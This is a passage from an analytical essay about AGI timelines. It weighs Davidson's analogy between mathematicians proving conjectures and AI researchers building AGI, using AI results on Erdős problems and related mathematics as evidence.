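Davidson replied with an invented example. Of five equally weighted estimates, four put AGI far away and one puts it near. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. On average, investing is worth 0.6, which is less than 1, so a forecaster who goes by the average doesn't invest. Under Halpern's rule, investing has a largest regret of 1 and not investing has one of 2, so the forecaster invests.

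A class that someone considers barely relevant would still rarely determine the decision. If the fifth estimate had less than half the weight of each of the others, the decision under Halpern's rule would also be not to invest. The conjecture figure has even less influence because it is neither the highest nor the lowest estimate.

### Are problems that are hard for people hard for machines?

Davidson's analogy compares mathematicians' attempts to prove conjectures with AI researchers' attempts to build AGI. Because people do the work in both cases, the analogy doesn't depend on how hard mathematics is for machines.

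Another argument about AGI assumes that tasks are about as hard for machines as they are for people. According to this argument, a system that can resolve questions that defeated mathematicians for decades must be close to doing everything else people can do. The argument has become more tempting since AI systems began settling famous problems.

The history of AI gives good reasons to doubt the analogy. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level in intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AGI did not follow soon afterwards. Being able to play chess was necessary for AGI, but it didn't show that a computer was close to it.

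Whether the same is true of systems that settle conjectures depends on whether they still fail at things people find easy. Whether they do is less clear than it was a few years ago. Language models have often solved simple puzzles that the previous generation could not, so a list of such failures soon goes out of date. Physical tasks, such as tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, are probably better examples. But Davidson's definition of AGI covers cognitive tasks, so a robot's failure at a physical task counts against it only if the cause is poor perception or planning.

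In 2021 Davidson gave four examples of tasks on which AI was not close to human performance: being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research. AI systems have since done important work in mathematics, which is one part of scientific research. Few people would call any of the four tasks easy, and success at one does little to show that AI can do the others.

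There is better evidence of uneven ability within mathematics. Thomas Bloom told Physics World in May 2026 that AI seemed to do much better at some kinds of mathematics than others. As far as he knew, it hadn't done anything interesting in category theory, a highly abstract field. This shows that mathematicians' sense of difficulty may be a poor guide to how hard a problem is for AI when comparing different fields. It doesn't show AI failing at a simple task, because category theory isn't easy for people either. The remark also predates the large releases of autumn 2026, and laboratories may simply have tried harder on Erdős problems.

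Within a field, how hard a problem is for humans appears to be a better guide to how hard it is for AI. The Erdős problems that AI solved early on were mostly the easier ones, and in Adamczewski and Bloom's official test the best model resolved only 3 per cent of the 68 that Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. Google DeepMind's system resolved under 3 per cent of the Erdős problems it attempted, but proved 44 of 492 (9 per cent) conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Mathematicians have probably given most of those conjectures less attention.

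Even in mathematics, the time people take to solve a problem is only a loose guide to how hard it is for a machine. Physics World describes an Erdős problem that mathematicians had failed to solve in 60 years of work. Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro the bare statement, and it found a proof of less than a page. The problem had been hard partly because mathematicians had started from Erdős's own framing, which used probability, while the model took another route. A long wait can therefore reflect mathematicians' shared habits, which machines may not have, as well as the depth of the problem.

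### The case that mathematical success is a sign of broad ability

Deep Blue could only play chess. Price used a general chatbot, which people also use to write letters and plan holidays, so its success in mathematics is better evidence of broad ability than Deep Blue's victory was.

The proofs themselves give some support for the analogy. OpenAI claimed that its model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an elementary question about points on a plane, using unexpected ideas from algebraic number theory. Applying ideas from one field to another is much of what people mean by general intelligence. The number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, said the result shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

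François Charton, an engineer at the mathematics start-up AxiomMath, was more cautious in Physics World the same month. He said theory building, or inventing new frameworks that other mathematicians adopt, was "completely out of reach right now". The two views are compatible, since a model could combine existing ideas brilliantly without creating a theory. AI has since contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have confirmed that the proof is correct but haven't yet worked out what new ideas it contains, so it is too early to tell whether it counts against Charton's view.

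Proving theorems is also only part of mathematics. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, told The Washington Post (2026) that people wrongly imagine "a box of conjectures" from which mathematicians pull one and try to prove it. She belongs to First Proof, which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. The project grades only proofs, because its members have no concrete proposal for measuring how well a system invents interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Tests on open conjectures therefore leave out the work of deciding what to ask, for which there is no agreed test.

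Mathematics also differs from most work in that a computer can check a finished proof. A laboratory can let a system make an enormous number of attempts, mark them automatically and train it on the ones that succeed. Nobody can do this for raising a child, and running a company gives slow and ambiguous results. Even a general system may therefore progress much faster in mathematics than in other work. Its success in mathematics is good evidence of broad ability at tasks with checkable answers, but weaker evidence of ability at other tasks.

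Under Davidson's definition, AGI arrives only when machines can do virtually every cognitive task, so its date depends on the tasks that are hardest for machines, no matter how early machines settle famous conjectures.

AI systems could bring that date forward by doing AI research themselves, and their mathematical ability might help directly with this. But much AI research consists of experiments that take time and computing power, and a good result on a small model may not hold for a large one. No program can verify that an idea will improve an AI system the way Lean verifies a proof. So systems that prove theorems may speed up work on the theoretical problems Bergal had in mind well before they speed up the rest of AI research.
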